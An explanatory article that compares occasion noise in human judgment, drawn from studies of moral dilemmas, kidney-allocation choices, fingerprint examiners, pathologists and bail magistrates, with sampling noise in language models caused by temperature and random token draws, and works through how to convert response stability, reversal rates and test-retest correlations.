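# Occasion-to-occasion noise in human judgment compared with sampling noise in language models

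## What do "occasion noise" and "sampling noise" mean?

Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case on different occasions, when nothing relevant has changed. Sampling noise is variation in a language model's answers to an identical prompt, which arises because the software chooses randomly among possible next words at each step. In both cases, someone who asks the same question twice can get different answers, but the causes differ and the usual measures of the two are not directly comparable.

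In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked volunteers over two weeks which of these two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work ten hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependent, has waited seven years, could work thirty hours a week afterwards and is overweight.

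A woman who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday may have been tired or in a hurry on Thursday. The case may be so close for her that anything could tip it. Or she may have thought about it since Monday and changed her mind, which isn't an error. In the 404-participant follow-up in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), some shifts in people's choices could have come from fatigue or wandering attention, and others from people working out what they think. A record of choices alone rarely settles which. Only the first kind of shift is occasion noise, so measurements of occasion noise in people may well include some real changes of mind.

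A model's answers vary for fewer reasons than a person's. A run is one complete answer or episode that a model produces from a given starting prompt, independently of any others. The model does not get tired or reconsider between runs. If it picks A in one run and B in the next, the prompt was identical, and the company had not changed the model, the random draw nearly always explains the difference.

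An experimenter can run a language model a thousand times from the same starting point, but nobody has ever done this with a person. We therefore have no equivalent test of the common belief that people have steadier values than language models.

### The parts of an error

The vocabulary for the human side comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They start from error. Take many judgments and subtract the right answer from each. The average of the resulting errors is the bias, and their scatter around that average (their standard deviation) is the noise. Once squared, the two add up:

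mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation was "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

Noise has three parts, which Sibony and Sunstein explain in *Noise*, their short digest of the book, using two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Level noise is the difference in how tough the judges are on average. Pattern noise is the difference in how they would rank the defendants, since a generally tough judge may go easy on certain offences and a lenient one may be hard on repeat offenders. Occasion noise is the variation within one judge, who would give a somewhat different sentence in the same case on a day when she was tired.

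The bookkeeping varies a little from one account to another. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer doctors, give two terms, level noise² plus pattern noise², and count occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. The remainder of pattern noise, the part that is there on every occasion, goes by the name of stable pattern noise. Written out in full:

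noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose two judges each sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster, then do so again a year later, when they have forgotten the files. The right sentences are 24 months for the burglary and 48 months for the fraud.

| Sentence in months | First occasion | Second occasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, burglary | 35 | 39 | 37 |
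| Judge 1, fraud | 51 | 47 | 49 |
| Judge 2, burglary | 21 | 17 | 19 |
| Judge 2, fraud | 53 | 57 | 55 |

The eight sentences average 40 months and the correct ones average 36, so the bias is 4 months. Level noise is the standard deviation of the judges' averages. Judge 1 averages 43 months and Judge 2 averages 37, each 3 months away from 40, so the level noise is 3 months. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) computes level noise the same way. For stable pattern noise, start with the burglar, who gets 28 months on average across both judges. Because Judge 1 runs 3 months high, we would expect him to give the burglar 31 months, but his average is 37. That gap is 6 months, and the other three rows are also off by 6, up or down, so the stable pattern noise is 6 months. The occasion noise is 2 months, because each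 sentence is 2 months away from that judge's own average for the case.

So noise² is 9 + 36 + 4 = 49, the noise is 7 months, and the mean squared error is 16 + 49 = 65. Squaring the eight errors directly and averaging them also gives 65.

Using only the first column, the pattern noise comes out at 4 months, and using only the second, it comes out at 8. With one column, we can't separate lasting disagreement between the judges from chance effects of the day, and most real datasets have only one. Kejriwal and colleagues had this problem in their own audit, where each person labelled each item at most once. They note that occasion noise is hard to separate from whatever other variation is left over.

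Kahneman treated occasion noise as a side issue. He told Nesterak that variation within one person is "very confusing" and that the book was mainly about differences between people. He also insisted that noise is a property of a collection of judgments, so it makes no sense to say that noise produced a single bad judgment.

When the judgments are moral, as in the kidney example, nobody has an answer key, so nobody can compute the bias. Noise can still be calculated, because that takes only the judgments themselves. But moral judgments also make it harder to apply Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's definition of noise, which includes the word "unwanted". *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a book notice in the Michigan Law Review, objects that this avoids the question of what makes variation undesirable, such as why the lenient judges should be the noisy ones. The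 objection seems fair for level noise, since a lenient judge can defend her leniency. It has less force for occasion noise, because hardly anyone would defend adding four months to a prison sentence because of the day of the week.

### How a language model draws an answer

A language model in ordinary use can give different outputs for the same input. It is therefore an exception to Sibony and Sunstein's claim that algorithms, unlike people, are free of noise because the same inputs should give the same outputs. Their claim does hold for a sentencing table.

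A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*)

Here *sᵢ* is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over all tokens, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new scores for the next token. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

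Suppose the kidney prompt allows only a one-letter reply, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives A a probability of 86% and B 14%. A's probability rises to 97% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 71% at a temperature of 2. Temperature only stretches or shrinks the gaps between the scores before the draw, without changing anything the model learned in training.

At very low temperatures, a model should always pick the top-scoring token, although Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. At high temperatures, a model can produce continuations that would otherwise almost never appear. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* has a Gemini model complete a sentence about a sunny sky at a temperature of 2.0, and lists "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today" as a possible ending alongside the more common "blue".

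Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a user sends. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message indicating that only the default value of 1 was allowed. An experimenter who tests such a model can measure sampling noise only at the setting the company chose.

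When a model answers with a single letter, only one draw determines the answer. When it writes out its reasoning first, it makes hundreds of draws before the answer, and an early one can influence the rest. For example, the reasoning may lean towards A if it happens to start with years of life gained, or towards B if it starts with the waiting list.

Runs are convenient for statistics because they share weights but no memory. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training fixes and that determine the scores. Answering a question does not change them, and the text of one run does not carry over to the next unless somebody pastes it in or the product has a memory feature switched on. So a model that had an 86% chance of answering A has an 86% chance again, whatever it answered before. An experimenter can also reproduce a particular run. According to *predictable outputs*,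 a guide from Cohere, which sells language models, two requests with the same seed (the number that starts off the random generator) return the same text, though an update to the model can change the result.

One psychological model of human choice uses the same arithmetic as a language model's sampling step. In the version described in *Noise in Cognition*, by Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, a person attaches a value to each option, random noise nudges each value up or down, and the person picks whichever comes out higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the chances of each choice obey the logistic formula, which is the softmax for two options. The same equation can therefore fit a person's choices and a language model's, but that doesn't mean the randomness arises in the same way. A language model's randomness enters in a separate step after the scoring,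 where an engineer can look at it directly. Researchers have to infer a person's noise from the answers, and Sanborn and colleagues argue that most of it arises in the thinking itself. They also report that successive human answers are autocorrelated, meaning they resemble each other more than independent draws would.

Sampling noise is also different from prompt sensitivity, which is the variation in a model's answers caused by changes in wording, order or context that should not matter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, lists the two as separate sources of variation and calls sampling the closest analogue to the error between a test and a retest. Human studies often mix the two. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients left and right and shuffled the order of their features between presentations, so that volunteers would be less likely to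 recognise a question they had already answered. The second question was therefore not quite identical to the first, and some of the variation they found could be a human version of prompt sensitivity. A model given exactly the same prompt each time faces an easier test of consistency, because this source of variation is absent.

### Three measures and how to convert them

Researchers report steadiness in at least three ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

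Response stability is the share of a person's repeated answers that match the answer that person gives most often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. With two options, it cannot fall below 50%, because one option must receive at least half of the answers. Boerstler and colleagues found an average of about 86% on the contested kidney cases in their larger study.

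It is tempting to conclude that people change their answer 14% of the time, and both kidney papers use wording close to that in their abstracts. But 14% is how often an answer departs from that person's usual one. The reversal rate is something else: the share of repeated judgments that land on the opposite side of the question the second time. It compares two answers with each other, and either of the two can be the odd one out. If a person picks A with a fixed probability *p*, independently each time, then A followed by B has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and B followed by A has the same. Together:

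probability that two answers disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.86, this gives 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. Two runs of the model with an 86% chance of answering A would also disagree about 24% of the time. They would disagree about 5% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 41% of the time at a temperature of 2.

Applying the formula to a group's average stability overestimates the reversal rate when people differ in stability. Suppose half of a group are perfectly stable and the other half have a stability of 72%, for an average of 86%. The first half never reverse and the second half reverse about 40% of the time, so the group's reversal rate is 20%, not the 24% that the formula gives for the average. The volunteers of Boerstler and colleagues varied by about this much (the standard deviation was around 14 percentage points), so about 20% is the better estimate for them. These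 calculations assume that each person's answers are independent. If people remember and repeat their previous answers, the reversal rate will be lower.

Short series also inflate measured stability. Someone who flips a coin for each answer has a true stability of 50%, but after ten answers one side will usually be ahead by luck, so the measured stability averages 62%. After two answers it averages 75%.

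The conversion can change how a comparison looks. Sanborn and colleagues cite a review of choices between gambles of similar value, in which people reversed themselves about 25% of the time when they saw the same pair again. Compared with a figure of 14% for kidneys, that makes people look far less consistent about money than about life and death. In the same units, the kidney figure is roughly 20%, which narrows the gap from about 11 percentage points to about 5.

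The third measure, the test-retest correlation, is the correlation across people between scores on a first and a second occasion. It depends both on how much people waver and on how much they differ from one another. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly defines reliability as the share of total variance that comes from real differences between subjects. If everyone in a group has a 99% chance of picking patient A on each occasion, only 2% reverse between two occasions. Yet the test-retest correlation is zero, because the few who picked B the first time are no more likely than anyone else to pick B the second time. If instead half the group has an 86% chance of picking A and the other half has an 86% chance of picking B, 24% reverse, which is twelve times as many, but the correlation is much higher, at about 0.52.

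This kind of correlation does not exist for a single model, because there is no population of subjects to compare. A researcher could compute one across many models or many questions, but the result would depend on how much those models or questions differed. Reversal rates on the same questions are a safer way to compare a person with a model.

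## How often do people reverse their own moral judgments?

When people judge the same moral dilemma twice, a week apart, they reverse about one judgment in seven. Reversals are rare in easy cases and more common in close ones. Most look like occasion noise, but a minority seem to last, and it is hard to tell the two kinds apart from people's choices alone.

### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which somebody can save several people by killing one. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same stories again. The researchers changed the characters' names so that fewer people would notice the repetition.

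| Dilemma | The act | Ratings that changed | Ratings that reversed | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Gas | Redirect poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a runaway railway car | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
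| Transplant | Kill a patient during surgery and give his organs to five others | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people in hiding | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Overall | | 49% | 14% | 0.66 |

About half of the ratings changed, by roughly two points on average. A change counts as a reversal only if it crosses the midpoint, "neither". The average reversal covered 3.6 of the six steps on the scale, so most were larger than a move from just one side of the midpoint to just the other. Another 11% of ratings moved to or from the midpoint.

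Transplant had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation, probably because most people rate it about the same, and correlations tend to be low when ratings vary little between people.

Reversals were spread across more than half the sample. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never reversed, 33% reversed once and 21% reversed more than once. If everyone had been equally prone to reverse, at the rates in the table, 41% would never have reversed. The sample may therefore include some unusually steady people, but not many.

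### Did they change their minds for a reason?

People sometimes change a moral judgment for a reason, for example after talking the footbridge case over with a friend, as moral philosophers recommend. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted to know how many of the reversals were like that. They assumed that a change of mind made for a reason should last, so they brought 241 of the participants back for a third week. The odds of reversing in the third week were about five times as high for judgments that had reversed between the first and second weeks as for judgments that had not. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

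That is a bit too strong. Consider what pure chance would produce. If a person says yes with a fixed probability *p* each time, she is as likely to go from yes to no as from no to yes. After yes and then no, she returns to yes with probability *p*. After no and then yes, she returns to no with probability 1 − *p*. Averaging the two:

probability of reversing back = ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

If every reversal were chance, half would reverse back a week later, however strongly people lean towards one answer. If every reversal were a lasting change of mind, hardly any would. The published odds ratio and the overall reversal rate of 12% between the second and third weeks together imply that roughly a third reversed back. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reports a higher odds ratio from an earlier analysis of the same data, which implies nearly 40%. Both figures are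 approximate because the odds ratios come from models that also adjust for differences between people and between dilemmas. They suggest that roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the reversals were chance and the rest lasted. In some of the lasting cases, people may simply have remembered the previous week's answer and repeated it.

The participants also filled in questionnaires about their willingness to revise beliefs and their enjoyment of hard thinking, and attempted seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. If reasons drive the changes in judgment, reflective people should change more. None of the three scores predicted whether ratings moved. People who enjoy thinking reversed their judgments slightly more, while people who did well on the puzzles reversed theirs slightly less. I would not put much weight on this test, because the questionnaire about enjoying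 thought had poor internal consistency and a reflective person may have settled her view of the trolley problem years ago.

Finally, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind on at least one. About 16% said it had, and these people made 19% of the reversals between the first two weeks. The researchers infer that reasoned changes account for only a small part of the total. But this group reversed only slightly more often than everyone else, so people's reports of having changed their minds seem to be a weak guide to whether they did.

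Comparing answers over longer gaps is another way to tell chance reversals from lasting changes, because only lasting changes accumulate over time. Rehren reanalysed a panel study by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, in which 127 people answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. They rated how far they agreed with general statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the area of morality, 10 to 15% of answers reversed over one year, and 13 to 20% over two and a half years.

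The average reversal rate was 13% after one year and 16% over the longer gap. If the one-year reversals had all been lasting changes that arrived at a steady pace, the rate over the longer gap should have been about 26%. On the dilemmas, the rate was 14% after only a week. The people and questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but most of the reversals seen after a year would probably have appeared after a week.

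### Choosing between kidney patients

With only two or three answers per person, it is hard to tell how consistent any one person is. In the kidney studies, each person answered the same question many more times. Boerstler and colleagues ran ten sessions of 60 patient pairs. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, and in the larger of their two studies, which analyzed 52 people, each of the six appeared twice per session. Average response stability was 99% or more on the three pairs the researchers had designed to be easy, and 86 to 88% on the three hard pairs. The stability on the hard pairs corresponds to a reversal rate of roughly 20%. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

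The 99% figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. On the easy pairs, more than 99% of all answers went to the same patient, so individuals could rarely have changed their answers. The hard pairs are more informative. On one of them the answers split 53% to 47%, which is compatible with anything from perfect consistency to choosing at random each time.

To find out what makes an answer unstable, Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person put on each feature, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. They then added the weights into a score for each patient. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer (the correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.43). The number of features to compare mattered less. One easy pair differed on all five features,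 as the hard pairs did, but people's answers to it were still 99% stable.

Haste did not explain the reversals either. On one hard pair, people averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on answers that matched it. The software also asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each person's 60 answers from each session, and compared the models from different sessions on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. For an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the same procedure produced models that agreed on only 89%. More than half of the disagreement between models therefore comes from the method, which gives each model only 60 answers to learn from.

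Models of two different people agreed on 73%, about six points below the agreement between models of one person on two days. Boerstler and colleagues find this small gap surprising. It is small partly because they trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, but the models of the same person on one session at a time. The models of different people therefore contained less error, which raised their agreement. The real gap between people's agreement with themselves and with others is probably wider than six points.

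Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version, with eight features per patient and 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, about two days apart. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time. The rates were lower for pairs where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Twenty per cent is high for this measure, since someone flipping a coin would average only 34 to 38% over six to ten answers.

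Their main aim was to separate noise from real changes of mind. They fitted a decision model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how far the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random new pairs. A person who wavers on close calls but weighs the features the same way every time should produce similar models. A person whose priorities are moving should not. They then split the participants at the median on both measures:

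| | Steady models | Shifting models |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models come closest to pure occasion noise. They used many features in much the same way in every session. In both groups with steady answers, people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 people with unsteady answers and unsteady models kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave to each.

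However, noisy answers also produce noisy models. A model fitted to 60 answers from someone who answers inconsistently will differ each time even if her priorities stay the same, which may be why the two measures of stability are so closely correlated (0.65). Drift should grow with the gap between sessions and noise should not, so comparing gaps of different lengths can help separate them. Agreement between the models did fall as the gap widened, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). The 153 people provide better evidence. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one of these people's sessions, its predictions grew worse the further ahead it had to predict, in three of the four sessions they tried, so some people's priorities do seem to have changed within two weeks.

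Even then, the choices do not show whether each of these changes came from reflection or fatigue, so Keswani and colleagues argue that future studies should also ask people for their reasons.

### Are the survey questions to blame?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously the objection that all of these numbers reflect the survey rather than people's moral judgments. People might judge a dilemma involving a real shark or gas leak the same way every week, but waver on an online questionnaire because imaginary cases don't engage them. Some of the reversals do look like mistakes. On Transplant, the average reversal covered 4.6 of the six steps on the scale, and a few participants may have mixed up its two ends.

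Carelessness can't explain much of the inconsistency in the kidney decisions, though. A participant who clicks at random will do so on easy pairs as well as hard ones, and fewer than 1% of answers on the easy pairs differed from the person's usual choice. Inattention at that level would account for less than one percentage point of the 12 to 14% on the hard pairs.

Political scientists have argued about the same pattern for decades. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, held that many citizens have no real opinion on the issues pollsters ask about and make up an answer on the spot. He tested this with people who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If the public contained only people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 would be answering at random, so their 1958 and 1960 answers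 should be uncorrelated. This prediction was almost exactly right for a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, and came close for the others.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error vague questions and answer categories introduce. He applied the estimates to the main earlier study and concluded that voters' attitudes are steady and that this error explained nearly all of the inconsistency in their answers.

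Converse's test cannot distinguish between the two theories. By the same algebra as for the dilemmas, someone with a real but noisy leaning who has just switched will also switch back half of the time, whether she leans 60% or 95% one way. The switchers' next answers are therefore uncorrelated with their last ones under either theory.

Repeating the question many times is more useful, because it shows how consistent each person is. Boerstler and colleagues found that stability on the hard kidney pairs averaged 86%, with a standard deviation across people of about 14 percentage points. If everyone had either always given the same answer or answered at random, that average would require about a third of people to be answering at random, and the standard deviation would be close to 20 points. A good number of people must therefore usually give one answer but sometimes give the other. This counts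 against the starkest version of Converse's view, at least for kidney decisions.

There is also evidence against Achen's explanation. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-way question twice within a single survey, with several similar questions in between. Most of the questions were choices between two invented political candidates, much like the kidney pairs. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time. Hardly anyone could have changed their mind through careful thought in those few minutes.

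Jenke and King then tried to lower the figure by improving the questions. They took four questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and compared the original wording with a version that followed current best practice. With the new wording, answers to two questions were slightly less stable and answers to the other two slightly more stable, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They also put the same question just before both presentations, so that people would have the same things in mind, but this did not help either. They conclude that neither poor questions nor missing opinions can explain most of the instability, and that much of it is randomness in the people themselves.

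The kidney results fit this well. People still wavered between a patient who would gain 25 years of life and one who would gain 20, a choice that seems to involve little vagueness. Achen's view is more plausible for the moral dilemmas, since a person may read "should" as "is allowed to" one week and "has a duty to" the next.

### Why averages look steadier than answers

People look much more consistent when researchers average many of their answers. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argued that averaging answers to questions on a broad political issue reveals stable opinions across most of the public. Helzer and colleagues (2017) found something similar for morality in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*. They asked two groups, of 130 and 327 adults, to make 32 moral judgments in eight contexts known to make people more or less willing to sacrifice one person for the greater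 good. People ranked consistently relative to one another across contexts, and consistency was close to perfect once the researchers combined the judgments.

The arithmetic behind this is straightforward. Suppose that answers to one question have a test-retest correlation of *r*, that answers to any two different questions correlate at *c*, and that the noise in one answer has nothing to do with the noise in the others. The test-retest correlation of an average over *k* questions is then:

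(*r* + (*k* − 1)*c*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

If *r* is 0.66, as for a typical sacrificial dilemma, and *c* is 0.3, the average of six dilemmas has a correlation of 0.86 between occasions, and the average of 32 has a correlation of 0.97. Averaging cancels out the noise in the individual answers, without making any of them steadier, and leaves the person's general leaning towards or against sacrifice. That leaning can be very stable even in someone who reverses their judgment on one dilemma in seven. Averaging would not remove the effect of a bad mood that pushed all of a day's answers in the same direction.

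The formula also affects how two well-known correlations compare. In another study, Helzer and colleagues gave 122 adults the same dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart and found a correlation of 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found 0.66 and describe their result as a replication. But Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of one dilemma at a time. Unless the five dilemmas had nothing in common, single answers in the earlier study must have had a correlation below 0.66, possibly because a yes-or-no answer records less information than a seven-point rating.

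Graham and colleagues retested people on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire after about five weeks and reported correlations of 0.68 to 0.82. Curry and colleagues reported 0.46 to 0.75 for the same questionnaire after a month. Rehren collects both sets of correlations, which are for averages of answers to several statements. Graham's participants were students with an average age of 20, while Curry's averaged 53. With that much variation between samples, the similarity between these correlations and the one for sacrificial dilemmas is weak evidence that all moral judgments are about equally stable.

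Correlations can also hide the effects of framing. If a change of context makes everyone slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, some people will change their answer from no to yes, but the correlation will stay high because everyone keeps the same rank. Helzer and colleagues' finding that people keep their relative standing is therefore compatible with context reversing a fair number of individual judgments.

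### What hard cases reveal about a person's values

People waver most when their own scores for the two patients are close. This suggests that their values may be steady and that only their close calls are noisy. Similarly, a kitchen scale that always distinguishes a melon from a grape may give inconsistent results when comparing two grapes.

But the easy cases are a weak test of people's values. In two of Boerstler and colleagues' three easy pairs, one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature. Anyone who thinks that longer waits, more years gained and more dependents count in a patient's favour will pick that patient, even if the weight they give each factor changes from one day to the next. Only the hard pairs show how people trade one consideration off against another, and those are the answers that change. So people are clearly steady about which considerations count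 and in which direction, but it is much less certain how steady they are about the trade-offs.

People with stable values might also waver. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who regards two patients as equally deserving can pick A one day and B the next without changing her view, though the choice matters to the patients. Giving patient A one more year of expected life could test this. A truly indifferent person should then choose A every time. If she still wavers, either her judgment is noisy or she finds the patients hard to compare rather than equal. The longer response times on wavering answers suggest that many participants found the choice hard and were not indifferent.

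Holding to a moral judgment when challenged is also different from giving the same judgment each time the question is asked. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes people see as moral tend to hold up when somebody challenges them directly. But someone can defend her view of the footbridge case against every argument on Monday and still give the opposite answer a week later, when nobody is arguing with her.

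For some purposes, the noise matters whatever its source. Psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and on Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's figures, about one person in seven would get a different label the following week. Philosophers who treat intuitions about cases as data have a related problem. If every dilemma has a single right answer, at least one judgment in each reversed pair is wrong. Since 14% of pairs were reversed, at least 7% of all the judgments must be wrong, though nobody can say which ones. Philosophers can avoid this conclusion by denying that every dilemma has a single right answer, and the closest dilemmas may well lack one.

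## How consistent are judges and other professionals with themselves?

When researchers give experts the same case twice without telling them, the experts typically change 10 to 20% of their decisions, and far more on difficult cases. Real courts never try the same case twice, so researchers can only infer how much occasion noise affects rulings. Most published figures on noise in the courts combine occasion noise with lasting differences between judges.

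### Showing an expert the same case twice

Experiments that give a professional the same case twice are hard to run, because the professional must not recognise the case or learn anything relevant in between, and few have time to repeat the work. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on the test-retest reliability of professional judgment and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Most of the research was in four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Average reliability differed between these areas, and between repeats in one sitting and repeats after a gap.

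In one of the better experiments, reported in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. An examiner compares a mark of the kind found at a crime scene with a clean print from a known person, and decides that they came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Each examiner received 25 pairs from the first test again. Nobody told them that they had seen these pairs before, or how well they had done the first time.

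The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions, and most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive". Of 265 correct matches in the main sample, they repeated 236, withdrew 20 for lack of information and changed 9 to exclusions. On pairs they had rated as difficult, they repeated 69% of matches and 70% of exclusions, compared with 92% and 88% on easier pairs.

The changes look more like noise than gradual shifts in the examiners' standards. Before comparing two prints, an examiner has to decide whether the crime-scene mark is clear enough to support a match. Examiners who saw the same mark twice within the first test, typically a week apart, changed this decision about 8% of the time, compared with about 10% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, as it did for the moral dilemmas.

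Ulery and colleagues also retested 226 missed matches, in which an examiner had wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers. Nobody had told the examiners about these mistakes, yet they repeated only 30% of them. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would make the same mistake 19% of the time. Examiners missed about 9% of matches overall, so if misses were random, about 9% would recur no matter who looked again. The rise from 9% to 19% suggests that some pairs are misleading for everyone, and the rise from 19% to 30% suggests that some examiners are especially prone to misses.

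Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples, also disagree with themselves mainly on unclear cases. Forty-nine American pathologists interpreted the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours they would need for various programming tasks. The consultants estimated 20 tasks in each of three sessions, held about a month apart, and six of the tasks appeared in two sessions. The higher of a consultant's two estimates for the same task exceeded the lower by 71% on average, and by about 50% in a typical case. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later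 estimated 30 for the same task. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7.

### Why some fields look more consistent than others

Software consultants seem far less consistent than fingerprint examiners, but much of the gap comes from the form of the answer. A consultant who estimates 10 hours and then 12 has changed her answer, while an examiner whose confidence shifts by the same proportion will usually reach the same conclusion. If the consultants' estimates were used only to judge whether each task would take more than eight hours, 34 of the 42 pairs that Grimstad and Jørgensen list (81%) would give the same answer both times, which is not very far below the examiners' rate.

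Measured consistency also depends on the choice of cases. Ulery and colleagues suggest that the evidence in prints varies continuously, while examiners have to sort it into a few categories, so small changes in perception affect the decision only near the borders between categories. In the first test, examiners all agreed on whether to declare a match for 257 of the 389 matching pairs in the main sample. On the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on 2 of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. A test of only easy pairs would therefore have made the same examiners look almost perfectly consistent.

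Moving the cutoff between categories can have a similar effect. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* covers pathologists who learned to estimate what share of a tumour's cells carry a certain protein. They scored the same 15 samples on two days. When asked whether the share was at least 1%, they changed their answer 4.1% of the time. When the cutoff was 50%, they changed it 8.6% of the time. The pathologists and samples were the same for both cutoffs, so neither skill nor sample quality can explain the difference.

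Some differences between fields are probably real. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite earlier research in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers, and other work in which people became less consistent under time pressure. They also advise giving estimators only relevant information, because irrelevant details can sway their estimates even when they know the details are irrelevant. Clear rules presumably improve consistency too. Ulery and colleagues note that fingerprint examiners have no numerical standard for how much evidence is enough, so the same examiner could apply different thresholds at different times.

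### English magistrates and the seven duplicates

Magistrates deciding on bail have little time and often incomplete information, and most are part-time volunteers. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, posted booklets of 41 invented cases to courts in England and Wales, and 81 magistrates completed them. For each defendant, the magistrate chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions and custody. Seven of the cases were copies of earlier ones with only the defendant's name changed.

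Dhami measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when someone agrees with herself no more often than chance and 1 when she always does. Magistrates averaged 0.69. Given how often they chose each option, that corresponds to changing about 18% of decisions, or between one and two of the seven. In a second study with 132 magistrates, two groups averaged 0.63 and 0.60, which corresponds to changing about 22% of decisions.

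In the first study, 29 of the 81 magistrates made the same decision both times on all seven duplicated cases. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reported that more than two-thirds were inconsistent, but the thesis gives 52 of 81, or 64%. If every magistrate had an 18% chance of changing each decision, about 25% would have been fully consistent by chance. The actual figure was 36%, so some magistrates are probably more consistent than others. The second study supports this less, because 19% were fully consistent and chance alone would give about 18%.

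Magistrates did not seem to know how consistent they were. They rated their confidence at 8.3 out of 10 on average, but the correlation between confidence and consistency was zero. Magistrates with more years on the bench were not significantly more consistent with themselves, though they disagreed less often with the majority of their colleagues, perhaps because they had learned what other magistrates would decide.

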